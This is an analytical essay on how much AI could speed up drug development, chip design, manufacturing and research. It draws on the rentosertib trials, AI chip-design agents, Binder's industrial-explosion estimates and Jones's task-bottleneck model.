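Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and often provide only part of the answer. By the formula for repeated attempts, if each drug had a 6.7% chance of approval, a company would need to start trials of 44 drugs to have a 95% chance of at least one approval. An AI could propose 44 drugs in an afternoon, but testing them would involve thousands of patients.

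### Rentosertib, from target to patients

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and untreated patients typically live for two or three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico used AI to choose a new target for the disease and then design rentosertib, a drug that blocks that target.

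The first program, PandaOmics, combined measurements from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, grants and trial records. The team limited the search to one large family of proteins and favoured targets that few others had pursued. The protein that ranked first, TNIK, was already known from work on cancer, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

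To test the method, the team trained its models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they could predict which targets drug companies would later pursue. This is a sensible test of whether the models can spot promising ideas early, but it only measures what interested companies, and most drugs that interest companies fail.

A second program, Chemistry42, then designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. It worked from shapes that other scientists had already measured, so the project didn't depend on AlphaFold. Some of the first compounds bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so chemists had to make and test improved versions. The team chose its candidate about 18 months after it began looking for a target, and later tested it in 78 healthy volunteers. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*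 (2025) reports that the company finished this early testing within 30 months of starting.

In the phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. On average, that amount rose by 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 who took the placebo.

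That difference of about 119 millilitres would matter a great deal if it were real, because existing drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were so small that chance could still explain it. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to 245 millilitres, which includes zero. The company also highlights the best of three doses, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. These numbers are too small to show whether the drug caused the difference, but liver damage was one of the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

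According to *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account, the trial recruited patients over nine months from June 2023, and the last patient finished in August 2024. The company then decided to skip a larger phase II trial in China and go straight to phase III, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Even so, Insilico Medicine (2026) did not announce the first phase III patient until 9 September 2026. The gap between the trials was 25 months, seven months longer than it had taken to find a target and design a drug for it.

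The phase III trial is due to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks of treatment. If recruitment takes 16.3 months, the industry average for 2025, the last patient will finish around January 2029. At the phase IIa trial's pace of about eight patients a month, recruitment would take 40 months and the last patient would finish in 2031. The company will probably use more hospitals and recruit faster than it did in phase IIa. But even if all 320 patients had started on the first day, there would be no full result before September 2027.

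Other companies face the same wait. In October 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb announced that a rival drug, admilparant, had worked in a phase III trial with about 1,255 patients, which also measured patients' lungs over 52 weeks (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*). The lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung function, but the higher dose's effect was not statistically significant, and the company has not explained why. Companies still need trials because of surprises like this.

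### How AI-designed drugs have fared

In June 2025 AJMC reported that no AI-discovered drug had yet passed a phase III trial. Whether one has since depends on what counts as AI-discovered. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib came from a company that used software combining physics simulations with machine learning, but the drug's target was already well known. In a phase III trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, compared with 14% for an approved drug with the same target. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027 whether to approve it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

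AI has already helped find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might treat COVID-19. Large trials later supported the idea, and the FDA approved this use in 2022. Doctors already knew how patients tolerated baricitinib, so it could skip most of the usual early stages of testing. Drugs found through searches like Peltz's could have the same advantage.

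In *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) compares drugs that small companies developed with and without AI. In phase I, 75% of the AI group succeeded, a much higher rate than in the other group, but the two groups did about equally well in phase II. Too few AI-designed drugs had reached phase III for a useful comparison.

If the phase I success rate rose from the industry's 47% to 75%, and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. A company would then need nine or ten candidates for each approval instead of 15. That would be a substantial gain, but the AI group was small, and most of its drugs acted on targets that researchers already knew. AI may be making compounds that people tolerate better without yet getting better at choosing which biological process a drug should act on.

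### Why better choices can matter more than speed

Suppose a company can afford to start 15 phase I trials a year and gets one approval a year. If AI removed all laboratory time, each drug would arrive about four years earlier, but the company would still get only one approval a year because it couldn't afford more trials. If AI instead doubled the phase II success rate by choosing better candidates, the 15 trials would lead to two approvals a year. Each approval would then take seven or eight fewer phase I trials and three or four fewer phase II trials.

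More effective drugs also need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. A trial that needs 80 patients instead of 320 takes much less time to recruit them.

Past success rates suggest that drug developers could make much better choices. BIO (2025) found that between 2006 and 2015, drugs in phase I had a 25.9% chance of eventual approval if developers used a biological marker, such as a mutation, to select patients, compared with 8.4% for other drugs. The marker may not explain the whole difference, since companies tend to use markers for diseases they already understand well. But an AI might improve that understanding.

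The analyst Jack Scannell has studied why better tools have not made drug development more efficient. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold by 2010. Over part of the same period, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

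Scannell and colleagues gave several reasons, including stricter regulators and competition from good, cheap older drugs. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley focused on another reason, that many laboratory tests poorly predict what happens in people. They measured how well a test predicts with a correlation, where 1 means the test ranks drugs exactly as patients' results would and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance. They calculated that raising the correlation by 0.1 could help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

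A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose both the test scores and the real benefits follow bell curves, and a company develops whichever compound scores best. Then

expected benefit = correlation × the top compound's lead in the test

where both the benefit and the lead are in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Compounds tested | Expected benefit with a correlation of 0.5 | Expected benefit with a correlation of 0.6 |
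|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Improving the test from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing ten times as many compounds if a company starts with 1,000, and about 30 times as many if it starts with 10,000. Robots that work day and night let the company test more compounds, which moves it down the table, where returns are sublinear. A more realistic laboratory model of the disease, or an AI that predicts human results better, improves the test, which moves the company to the right.

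However, an AI can't find out how good a laboratory test is by reasoning alone, because the test's results have to be compared with what happened to patients. For many diseases, few drugs have been through both the laboratory test and trials in patients. Scannell and Bosley add that good models tend to fall out of use. Once a reliable model has led to effective drugs for a disease, companies move on to the remaining diseases, which often have poor models.

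The decline that Scannell described seems to have stopped. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which he co-wrote, found that productivity had risen somewhat since about 2010. It attributed much of the rise to better information, such as genetic evidence about the causes of disease, which helps companies drop bad ideas sooner. This is a hopeful precedent for AI because it suggests better decisions can improve results even though trials remain slow.

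### Slow diseases and slow institutions

Some of the ten years of trials and review is spent waiting for biological changes. A lung patient gets worse over months, so doctors have to wait to see whether a drug slows the decline. They can shorten the wait by enrolling many more patients. If a drug's benefit grows steadily, it is 4.3 times as large after 52 weeks as after 12, so a 12-week trial would need about 19 times as many patients to detect it, or about 6,000 instead of 320.

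A short trial would also miss harm that takes a year to appear. Analysis can't find a side effect that hasn't happened yet, although a better model of human biology might help doctors decide what to look for. An early warning sign in the blood could shorten some trials. In the rentosertib trial, levels of a protein involved in scarring fell most in patients whose breathing improved. But regulators can't rely on such a marker until researchers show in longer trials that it predicts how patients fare.

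The other delays are institutional. Companies have to find patients, negotiate with hospitals, raise money, decide whether to continue and wait for regulators. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025. The table shows the effect of removing the delays one at a time, assuming recruitment takes 16.3 months in each of the three phases.

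| What remains | Years from target to approval |
|---|---|
| The usual process | 14.8 |
| No laboratory or animal work | 10.5 |
| No recruitment time either | 6.4 |
| Only the time that one patient spends in each trial | 1.3 |

The last row allows four weeks for phase I and uses rentosertib's 12 weeks for phase II and 52 weeks for phase III. This minimum is unrealistic because developers often need several trials in each phase and have to analyse one before designing the next. For a drug meant to prevent dementia, the minimum would be many years. But for lung fibrosis, institutions cause far more of the delay than either the laboratory or the disease. AI could reduce some of the institutional delay by searching medical records for suitable patients or preparing the next trial while the current one is running. Companies already use it for these tasks, though the 2025 figures show no overall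 gain in speed.

### How the COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

The COVID-19 vaccines show how far institutional delays can shrink. Moderna settled its vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, only days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Even instant design would have saved a few days at most.

Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July and enrolled more than 43,000 people in under four months, or about 12,000 a month, compared with eight a month in the rentosertib trial. By November, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group had caught COVID-19 with symptoms, so the vaccine was about 95% effective. The trial was fast partly because the virus was widespread. If infections had been a tenth as common, the researchers would have needed ten times as many volunteers or about ten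 times as long.

Governments had also removed most of the financial risk by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could overlap the trial phases and start manufacturing early. Regulators examined data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Years of work on related coronaviruses had already shown scientists which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape.

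Few of these conditions apply to lung fibrosis. Patients are scarce, the disease changes slowly, and no government is likely to buy 100 million doses of an unproven drug. The vaccines make it more plausible that a very effective drug could be tested and approved in about a year, as Amodei hopes, but only where the benefit is large and appears within weeks. More money, parallel trials and faster reviews could also help with other drugs, and none of these depends on AI.

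Developing the vaccines quickly also meant that regulators knew less about their safety when they first authorised them. They had about two months of safety data for a typical participant, and the FDA did not fully approve the Pfizer vaccine until August 2021. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 recipients. A trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would probably have had no cases, and doctors recognised the disorder only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

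## Chips and robots: fast design and slow manufacture

Chip designers can simulate a chip in far more detail than anyone can simulate a patient, so unlike vaccine makers, they can look for rare faults before they build anything. But once they finish the design, they wait months for a factory to make the chip.

### From design to working chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chipmaking into 13 stages. Engineers decide what the chip should do and describe it precisely in a hardware language. They verify that the description behaves correctly, and software turns it into a layout of logic gates and wires. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, which are stencils for printing each layer of the chip, and puts silicon wafers through thousands of steps.

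| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design, verification and layout | 18 to 36 months |
| Making the wafers | 3 to 4 months |
| Assembly and testing | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Stress tests at high temperature | 3 to 7 days, or up to 6 weeks for cars and aircraft |

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives the design time, which applies to the most advanced chips. These cost well over $400 million each to bring to market. The time for assembly and testing comes from ECIA, an electronics trade association. The first few wafers can arrive within 8 to 12 weeks, and companies can pay for priority to save several more weeks.

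A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. If the first chips have a serious fault, the company usually has to buy new masks and wait for the factory again. That is why companies often spend more than half of the budget on verification.

### Testing a chip before it exists

Simulation works well for chips because engineers build them from standard parts. The factory supplies a catalogue of tens of thousands of small circuits, with the speed and power use of each. The design describes exactly what the chip should do at every tick of its clock, so a computer can work out the result, whereas biologists have no such description of a human cell.

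Engineers set rules for valid inputs, and software generates millions of random test cases that follow them. The software then compares the simulated chip's output with that of a reference model and reports any difference. A large chip may need tens of thousands of tests, but a company with enough computers can run them at the same time.

Extra computers help less with a single long test, such as starting an operating system. For that, engineers use an emulator, a large machine whose reprogrammable chips are set up to behave like the new design. Emulators run at about 50 million clock ticks a second, roughly 1,000 times as fast as software simulation. A finished chip running at 3 billion ticks a second does in one second what takes an emulator a minute and software simulation 17 hours.

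No company can simulate a chip's response to every possible input, because even a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 of them. Some programs can prove that a circuit behaves correctly for every input without simulating it, but they can't yet handle a whole chip.

Most chips therefore still contain faults when they first come back from the factory. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of chip engineers reported success with the first version, down from 14.4% in 2024. The historical figure was about 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, but the survey has changed how it recruits people, so the older figures are less comparable. Chips now combine more processors, software and security features, which can interact in ways that engineers didn't think to test.

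Simulation is also less useful for inventing a new manufacturing process. Designing a chip for a known process is mostly computation, but developing a new process takes repeated physical experiments, as in the A-Lab. The first design kit for a new process relies on simulated physics, and later versions add measurements from real test wafers. Intel's customers had an early kit for its 18A process in September 2022. The final kit followed in July 2024, and Intel launched its first processors made with 18A in January 2026.

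### What AI has contributed to chip design

Google's AlphaChip was an early attempt to speed up layout. It places a chip's large blocks, such as memory, one at a time, gets a score for the result and learns which arrangements score well. In 2021 Google researchers reported in Nature that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those engineers spent months on. Google has since used it for several generations of its AI chips.

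Other researchers couldn't check those results directly because Google's chip designs are secret. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had used too little compute and had not first trained the program on other chips.

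Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used a stronger form of simulated annealing in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. A revised version also covers Google's latest release and its advice on practice. They still regard the benefits of practice and the method's ability to handle larger chips as unconfirmed. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) favours learning from human experts' layouts and adds that AlphaChip learns inefficiently.

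Older software can also place blocks quickly, so comparing AlphaChip only with human engineers exaggerates its contribution. Placement is just one part of chip design, and saving a month on it would shorten a 27-month design by only 4%.

Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with helping to design Google's next AI chips, but gives no figure for the time or money saved. One contribution, which Google described in 2025, was removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google did report that a better rule from AlphaEvolve for assigning jobs to computers recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide. Google could apply that rule to machines it already owned, but had to wait for a new chip to use the improved circuit.

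AI agents can now do much more of the design work. Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor gave their agent a 219-word description of a small processor. Within 12 hours it had written the design, tested it and produced several complete layouts. When the processor gave a wrong result, the agent compared each step with a standard simulator and found that the processor was carrying out instructions it should have skipped.

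The processor was about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Without its memory, it was so small that about 300,000 copies would fit in the largest area a chipmaking machine can print at once. Verkor used an academic design kit that doesn't match any real factory's process, so the layout wasn't ready to manufacture.

The agent also made basic mistakes. It once reasoned that a design with fewer lines of code would run faster, as if the design were ordinary software, and corrected itself only after seeing the timing results. It sometimes produced a much slower processor when the description didn't set a measurable target for clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the agent still needs guidance from experienced designers.

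Two months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a new version could handle tasks 80 times as large. In 80 hours it designed an accelerator (a chip specialised for running AI models) with 5,129 arithmetic units. Verkor ran the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a new configuration. This lets them test a design on hardware without waiting for a factory to make it, though the design usually runs much slower than it would on a custom-made chip.

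In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI had taken under two weeks to design and verify an accelerator called Redwood from a specification written by two people. Redwood too runs on an FPGA. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection", because nobody can measure the finished chip's speed until a factory has made one.

People still choose the goals in some of this work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents improved a simple processor and measured each change on an FPGA, while a person suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

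### How much faster a chip could arrive

Krishna and colleagues expect tools like theirs to cut the design time for the most complex chips from 18–36 months to 3–6 months. This forecast comes from a company that sells such a tool. The table uses the midpoint of each range and is based on the assumption that a chip normally needs two factory runs of 3.5 months each, plus three months of testing and corrections.

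| | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design takes 27 months | 37 months | |
| Design takes 4.5 months | 14.5 months | 2.6 times |
| Design is instant | 10 months | 3.7 times |
| Design takes 4.5 months and works first time | 11 months | 3.4 times |
| Design takes 4.5 months and each factory run takes 15 days | 8.5 months | 4.4 times |

A design that takes 4.5 months but works the first time reaches customers almost as soon as an instant design that needs a second run, and it also saves the company a set of masks. Better verification could therefore be worth almost as much as infinitely fast design. AI agents can write and run more tests, but they also have to think of the unusual situations that human engineers miss.

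The last row is based on a promise by Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker. According to Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra fast cycle time at 2nm*, the company plans to complete urgent runs in 15 days and start mass production in 2027. Priority wafers go through the same steps as other wafers, so the weeks saved must be time that ordinary wafers spend waiting for machines. A factory could shorten the wait by keeping spare machines, but it would then make fewer chips for the same investment. AI might also shorten it through better scheduling.

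### Know-how that nobody has written down

A factory also needs knowledge that isn't in any design file. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML and use mirrors from the German company Zeiss. According to Noahpinion, if one of these mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Few other companies, if any, can make such mirrors.

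Noah Smith argues that even Zeiss doesn't fully know how it does this, because the method consists of countless small tricks that different employees have learned, often without noticing. There is no document for spies to steal or for an AI to learn the tricks from, and no former employee could explain more than a small part. Google DeepMind says scientists can put some of their practical knowledge into text files for AI agents, but that only works for tricks people know they use.

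Smith's answer is to use the same method as in his imagined rare-earth refinery, where an AI without exceptional intelligence learns from recordings of the work. He imagines companies improving their production methods five times as fast as today, and thinks weaker companies could catch up with the leaders.

He gives no measured example of a factory that has done this. Chip factories are the closest precedent, because they already collect a lot of data on defects and use it to refine their processes. That shows detailed measurement can improve production, but not that AI would make the improvement five times as fast.

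The idea should work best in factories that make many identical things quickly. Suppose a change would raise the share of good parts from 90% to 91%. A factory would need to make about 13,500 parts with the change and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 10,000 parts a day, that takes less than three days. ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, so Zeiss probably makes only hundreds of mirrors a year for them. The same test would take Zeiss decades. Zeiss can learn more from each mirror by measuring its whole surface instead of just passing or failing it, but it would still have few chances to experiment.

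Recording workers may also help weaker companies less than Smith hopes. A company that can't make good mirrors would be recording workers who don't know the tricks. Its AI would have to discover the tricks by experiment, and each experiment would take as long as making a mirror. Zeiss would benefit more directly, because it could preserve its best workers' techniques before they retire.

### Robots that build robots

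A large AI workforce would soon run short of robots, instruments and buildings for its experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that these could multiply rapidly in an "industrial explosion". Today, a second factory is of little use without people to work in it. If robots could do nearly all the work, including mining, construction and making more robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit production.

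Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes robots replace all workers but production methods stay the same. If the economy reinvested everything it made, its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months.

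An example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose machines worth $100 make $110 worth of new machines each year, while $10 worth of old ones wear out. If the owners keep all the new machines, they have $200 worth after a year. If they devote half of the machines' output to consumer goods instead, they have $145 worth.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
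|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| Half | 45% | 1.9 years | 41-fold |
| A quarter | 17.5% | 4.3 years | 5-fold |

If laboratories grew at the fastest of these rates, scientists could run eight times as many experiments at once after three years, though no single experiment would finish sooner.

Growth would also start slowly, because there are few capable robots today and few machine tools for making more. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, but electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

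### What could slow the growth

Binder doesn't expect a general shortage of materials, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth greatly. He does expect cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. If countries also chose not to burn coal and gas, he thinks the doubling time would be closer to two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that collecting the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would allow energy use to rise 100-fold, which is fewer than seven doublings.

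A shortage of one specialised part is a more serious problem. Binder's tables show how many dollars' worth of machinery a chip factory buys, but not whether the supplier could double its output in a year. If Zeiss can't make the mirrors for ASML's machines any faster and nobody else can make them, extra money and steel won't produce more machines. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect growth, but that doesn't address a shortage in which no more parts are available at any price.

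Binder replies to a similar objection that people could do any work that robots can't. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned most of the remaining tasks by then. But this assumes that people can move easily between jobs, and a lorry driver, for example, can't quickly learn to polish mirrors for Zeiss.

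Permits could slow growth much more than they do today. If building a factory takes one year and getting permission takes two, and each generation of factories must wait for the one before, output doubles every three years instead of every year, and grows tenfold in a decade instead of 1,024-fold. Companies could avoid some of the delay by applying early. Binder thinks the profits would be so large that some state or country would allow rapid building, and others would feel pressure to follow. However, a permissive country might still depend on parts from a stricter one.

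Chipmakers can already expand production quickly when demand is strong. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, aims to start mass production of its newest chips at five facilities in the first year, which is unprecedented. But TSMC can do this only because it began building those facilities years earlier.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth and finds that most are unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The questions it leaves open include regulation and physical bottlenecks.

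Current robots are also far from being able to run an economy. In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. By August 2026, according to Binder, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The machinery is often good enough, since a surgeon can use a robot to peel a quail's egg without tearing the membrane. Robots are limited mainly by their control, which is not as good as the surgeon's.

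Binder's forecast therefore starts only when AI can do all the mental work that people do, including controlling machines in real time. He says current systems are not close to that.

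## Calculating the speed-up and comparing the cases

Binder's forecast starts only when AI can do every kind of mental work. Until then, people and machines will share research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how fast research could go during that period. The speed depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks limit overall progress.

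### How the model works

Jones treats research as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and analysing it. People can do all of them and machines can do some. The machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses a machine wherever that costs less than a person, and divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

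The laboratory does each task at some rate *r*, which depends on how much it spends on the task and how good the person or machine is. The pace of research is an average of these rates:

pace of research ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ (theta) sets the type of average. A θ of 1 gives the ordinary average, which one very fast task can raise without limit. A θ of −1 gives the harmonic mean, which stays close to the slowest rates. The table shows the pace of a project with two equally important tasks. Both start at a rate of 1, and only one gets faster.

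| Rate of the improved task | Ordinary average (θ = 1) | Geometric mean (θ = 0) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Infinite | No limit | No limit | 2 |

Jones uses −1 in most of his examples, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At that value, a company with a million AI researchers and no new chips could at most double its pace.

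### Why θ might be −1

The value comes mainly from a 2019 study that Jones wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how a team's success depends on its members across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, so weak members held their teams back more than they would under an ordinary average.

Jones has other reasons too. Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts as a harmonic mean, so θ is −1 in computing. In many projects, one failed task ruins the whole project, which rules out values above zero. And computers have already made some tasks enormously faster without doing the same for whole fields. Jones would need a lifetime to invert one large matrix by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' progress in understanding the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much.

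The matrix example is weaker evidence for strict bottlenecks than it seems. Economics may have sped up little because inverting matrices was a small part of the work. If it were 1% of an economist's work, doing it a million times faster would raise a geometric mean of task speeds by only 15%, even though that mean has no upper limit.

The 2019 estimate has a different weakness. Jones acknowledges in a footnote that it comes from differences between people, not machines. Two scientists on a team may differ a lot in ability, but neither does a task a million times better than the other. Jones suggests estimating θ directly by varying how well each task in a project is done and measuring the effect on the result. Until someone does that for AI, −1 is a sensible working value with a wide margin of error.

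### From 1.44 to 225

With θ at −1, all of Jones's upper limits reduce to one formula. Let *u* be the share of the present research budget that goes to tasks AI can't improve. If AI becomes infinitely good at everything else, then

greatest speed-up = 1/*u*²

About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for staff. If machines account for the other third and all become infinitely good, while people's work stays the same, *u* is 2/3 and research goes 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a telescope or a building. If it can do only half of the machine tasks, *u* is 5/6 and research goes at most 1.44 times as fast.

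| What AI does infinitely well | Budget share it can't improve | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of the machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

Returns to ability are steeply sublinear as long as the machines do the same tasks. In the second row, machines ten times as good as today's would speed research up 1.7-fold, machines a hundred times as good would speed it up 2.0-fold, and machines a thousand times as good would speed it up 2.2-fold.

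By contrast, the limit rises faster as AI takes over more tasks and less human work remains. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over a little more than half of what human researchers do, however brilliant it was. If people now do half of all tasks and AI took over 60% of those, machines would also have to be about 100 times as good as today's. If it took over 80%, they would only have to be ten times as good. Jones concludes that automating more tasks matters more than being brilliant at a few.

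Automation alone wouldn't be enough, however. If machines no better than today's took over every human task, the pace would rise only 2.25-fold.

The largest figure in the table, 225, also depends on the generous assumption that telescopes and buildings are infinitely good too. If half of the spending on machines goes to things AI can't improve, the same formula gives 18. Even if AI then did all of the human work, the limit would be 36.

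The choice of θ matters just as much. The limits of 2.25 and 225 become 1.8 and 58 with θ at −2, and 3.4 and 3,375 with θ at −0.5. So the model is much more useful for identifying which facts a forecaster needs than for making a forecast.

These figures describe the first effect of better AI. The pace will later drop back somewhat if each discovery makes the next one harder, as Jones thinks the evidence suggests for both computer chips and the economy as a whole. He also expects slow fields to hold back the economy just as slow tasks hold back a field. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a calculation of this effect by another economist, Chad Jones. If AI did all mental work, which makes up about a third of the economy, total output would rise by only 50%.

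Small multiples can still matter a lot over time. Jones imagines productivity growth rising from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a 1.44-fold increase. After 150 years, people would be about 47 times as rich as today instead of about 15 times.

### Money can't buy back waiting time

For the same case, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5 and Jones gets 2.25. The difference comes from how the laboratory uses the money it saves.

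Suppose a project takes two years of people's work followed by one year of machines' work, and the laboratory divides its budget in the same proportion. Infinitely fast machines would cut the project from three years to two, which is the speed-up of 1.5 given by Amdahl's law. They would also free a third of the budget. In Jones's model, the laboratory spends that money on more staff. With 1.5 times as many people, it finishes the two years of work in 16 months, so the total speed-up is 36 months divided by 16, or 2.25.

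The second step works only if extra people make the remaining work go faster. They would speed up reading 10,000 images, but following patients for two years would still take two years. Amdahl's law is therefore the better guide to how soon a single project can finish when the slow part is waiting.

Waiting can cost little, so its share of the budget may be a poor guide to its share of the time. In the Berkeley group's nitrogen laboratory, heating took 94% of the time needed for a sample. If furnaces took 10% of the budget (an invented figure), the formula would allow research to go 100 times as fast, even though no sample would be ready more than about 6% sooner. The laboratory could achieve part of that speed-up by spending its savings on more furnaces, which would let it make many more materials for the same money. But a chemist who needed one result before planning the next would wait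 almost as long as before.

The two formulas also set different conditions for Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in ten years. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if no more than a tenth of the present delay remains. Under Jones's formula, AI could leave just under a third of present spending unaffected. The second condition is much easier to meet, and it applies if biology consists mostly of separate discoveries that laboratories can pursue side by side. Jones is still doubtful. He says that with θ at −1, Amodei's millions of geniuses would fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

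### Better choices can remove tasks

In Jones's model, the list of tasks stays the same no matter how intelligent the AI is, but a better scientist can also avoid some of the work. If better planning halved the two years of human work in the example above, Amdahl's limit would rise from 1.5 to 3, not counting any further gain from spending the laboratory's savings.

Agrawal and colleagues use a model that captures this better. They divide science into four stages (choosing questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them) and multiply the productivity of each stage together. Doubling productivity at any one stage then doubles total output, with no upper limit.

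Both models can be right because they apply to different kinds of improvement. A project's total time is the sum of the time each step takes, so speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others. But a drug's chance of approval is the product of its success rates at each stage, so doubling a company's phase II success rate would double its approvals. An AI that designs compounds faster soon reaches the limits Jones calculates, while one that designs compounds more likely to work can go well beyond them.

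That gain is also limited, because no success rate can exceed 100%. Agrawal and colleagues assume that good choices will depend on human judgement for roughly the next ten years, especially where data are scarce. Their model shows how valuable better choices would be, but not that AI can make them.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases that have results. Nobody has measured what share of the tasks AI does in each case, so the column for that share describes the tasks instead.

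| Case | Verifier | Turnaround time | Room for parallel work | Tasks automated | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | The event itself | Weeks to months | Little: ten selected bots beat all 274 | Research and forecast | Bots about level with experts |
| Weather | Later measurements | Days | Large for computing, none for the atmosphere | The forecast, but not the observations | Errors up to 20% smaller on some measures |
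| Mathematics | Proof checker | Hours to days for many results | Very large | Nearly everything in some proofs | Several famous problems solved in 2026 |
| AI research | Training runs | Longer for larger models | Limited by chips | Engineering more than ideas | In one test, 15% of a human method's gain |
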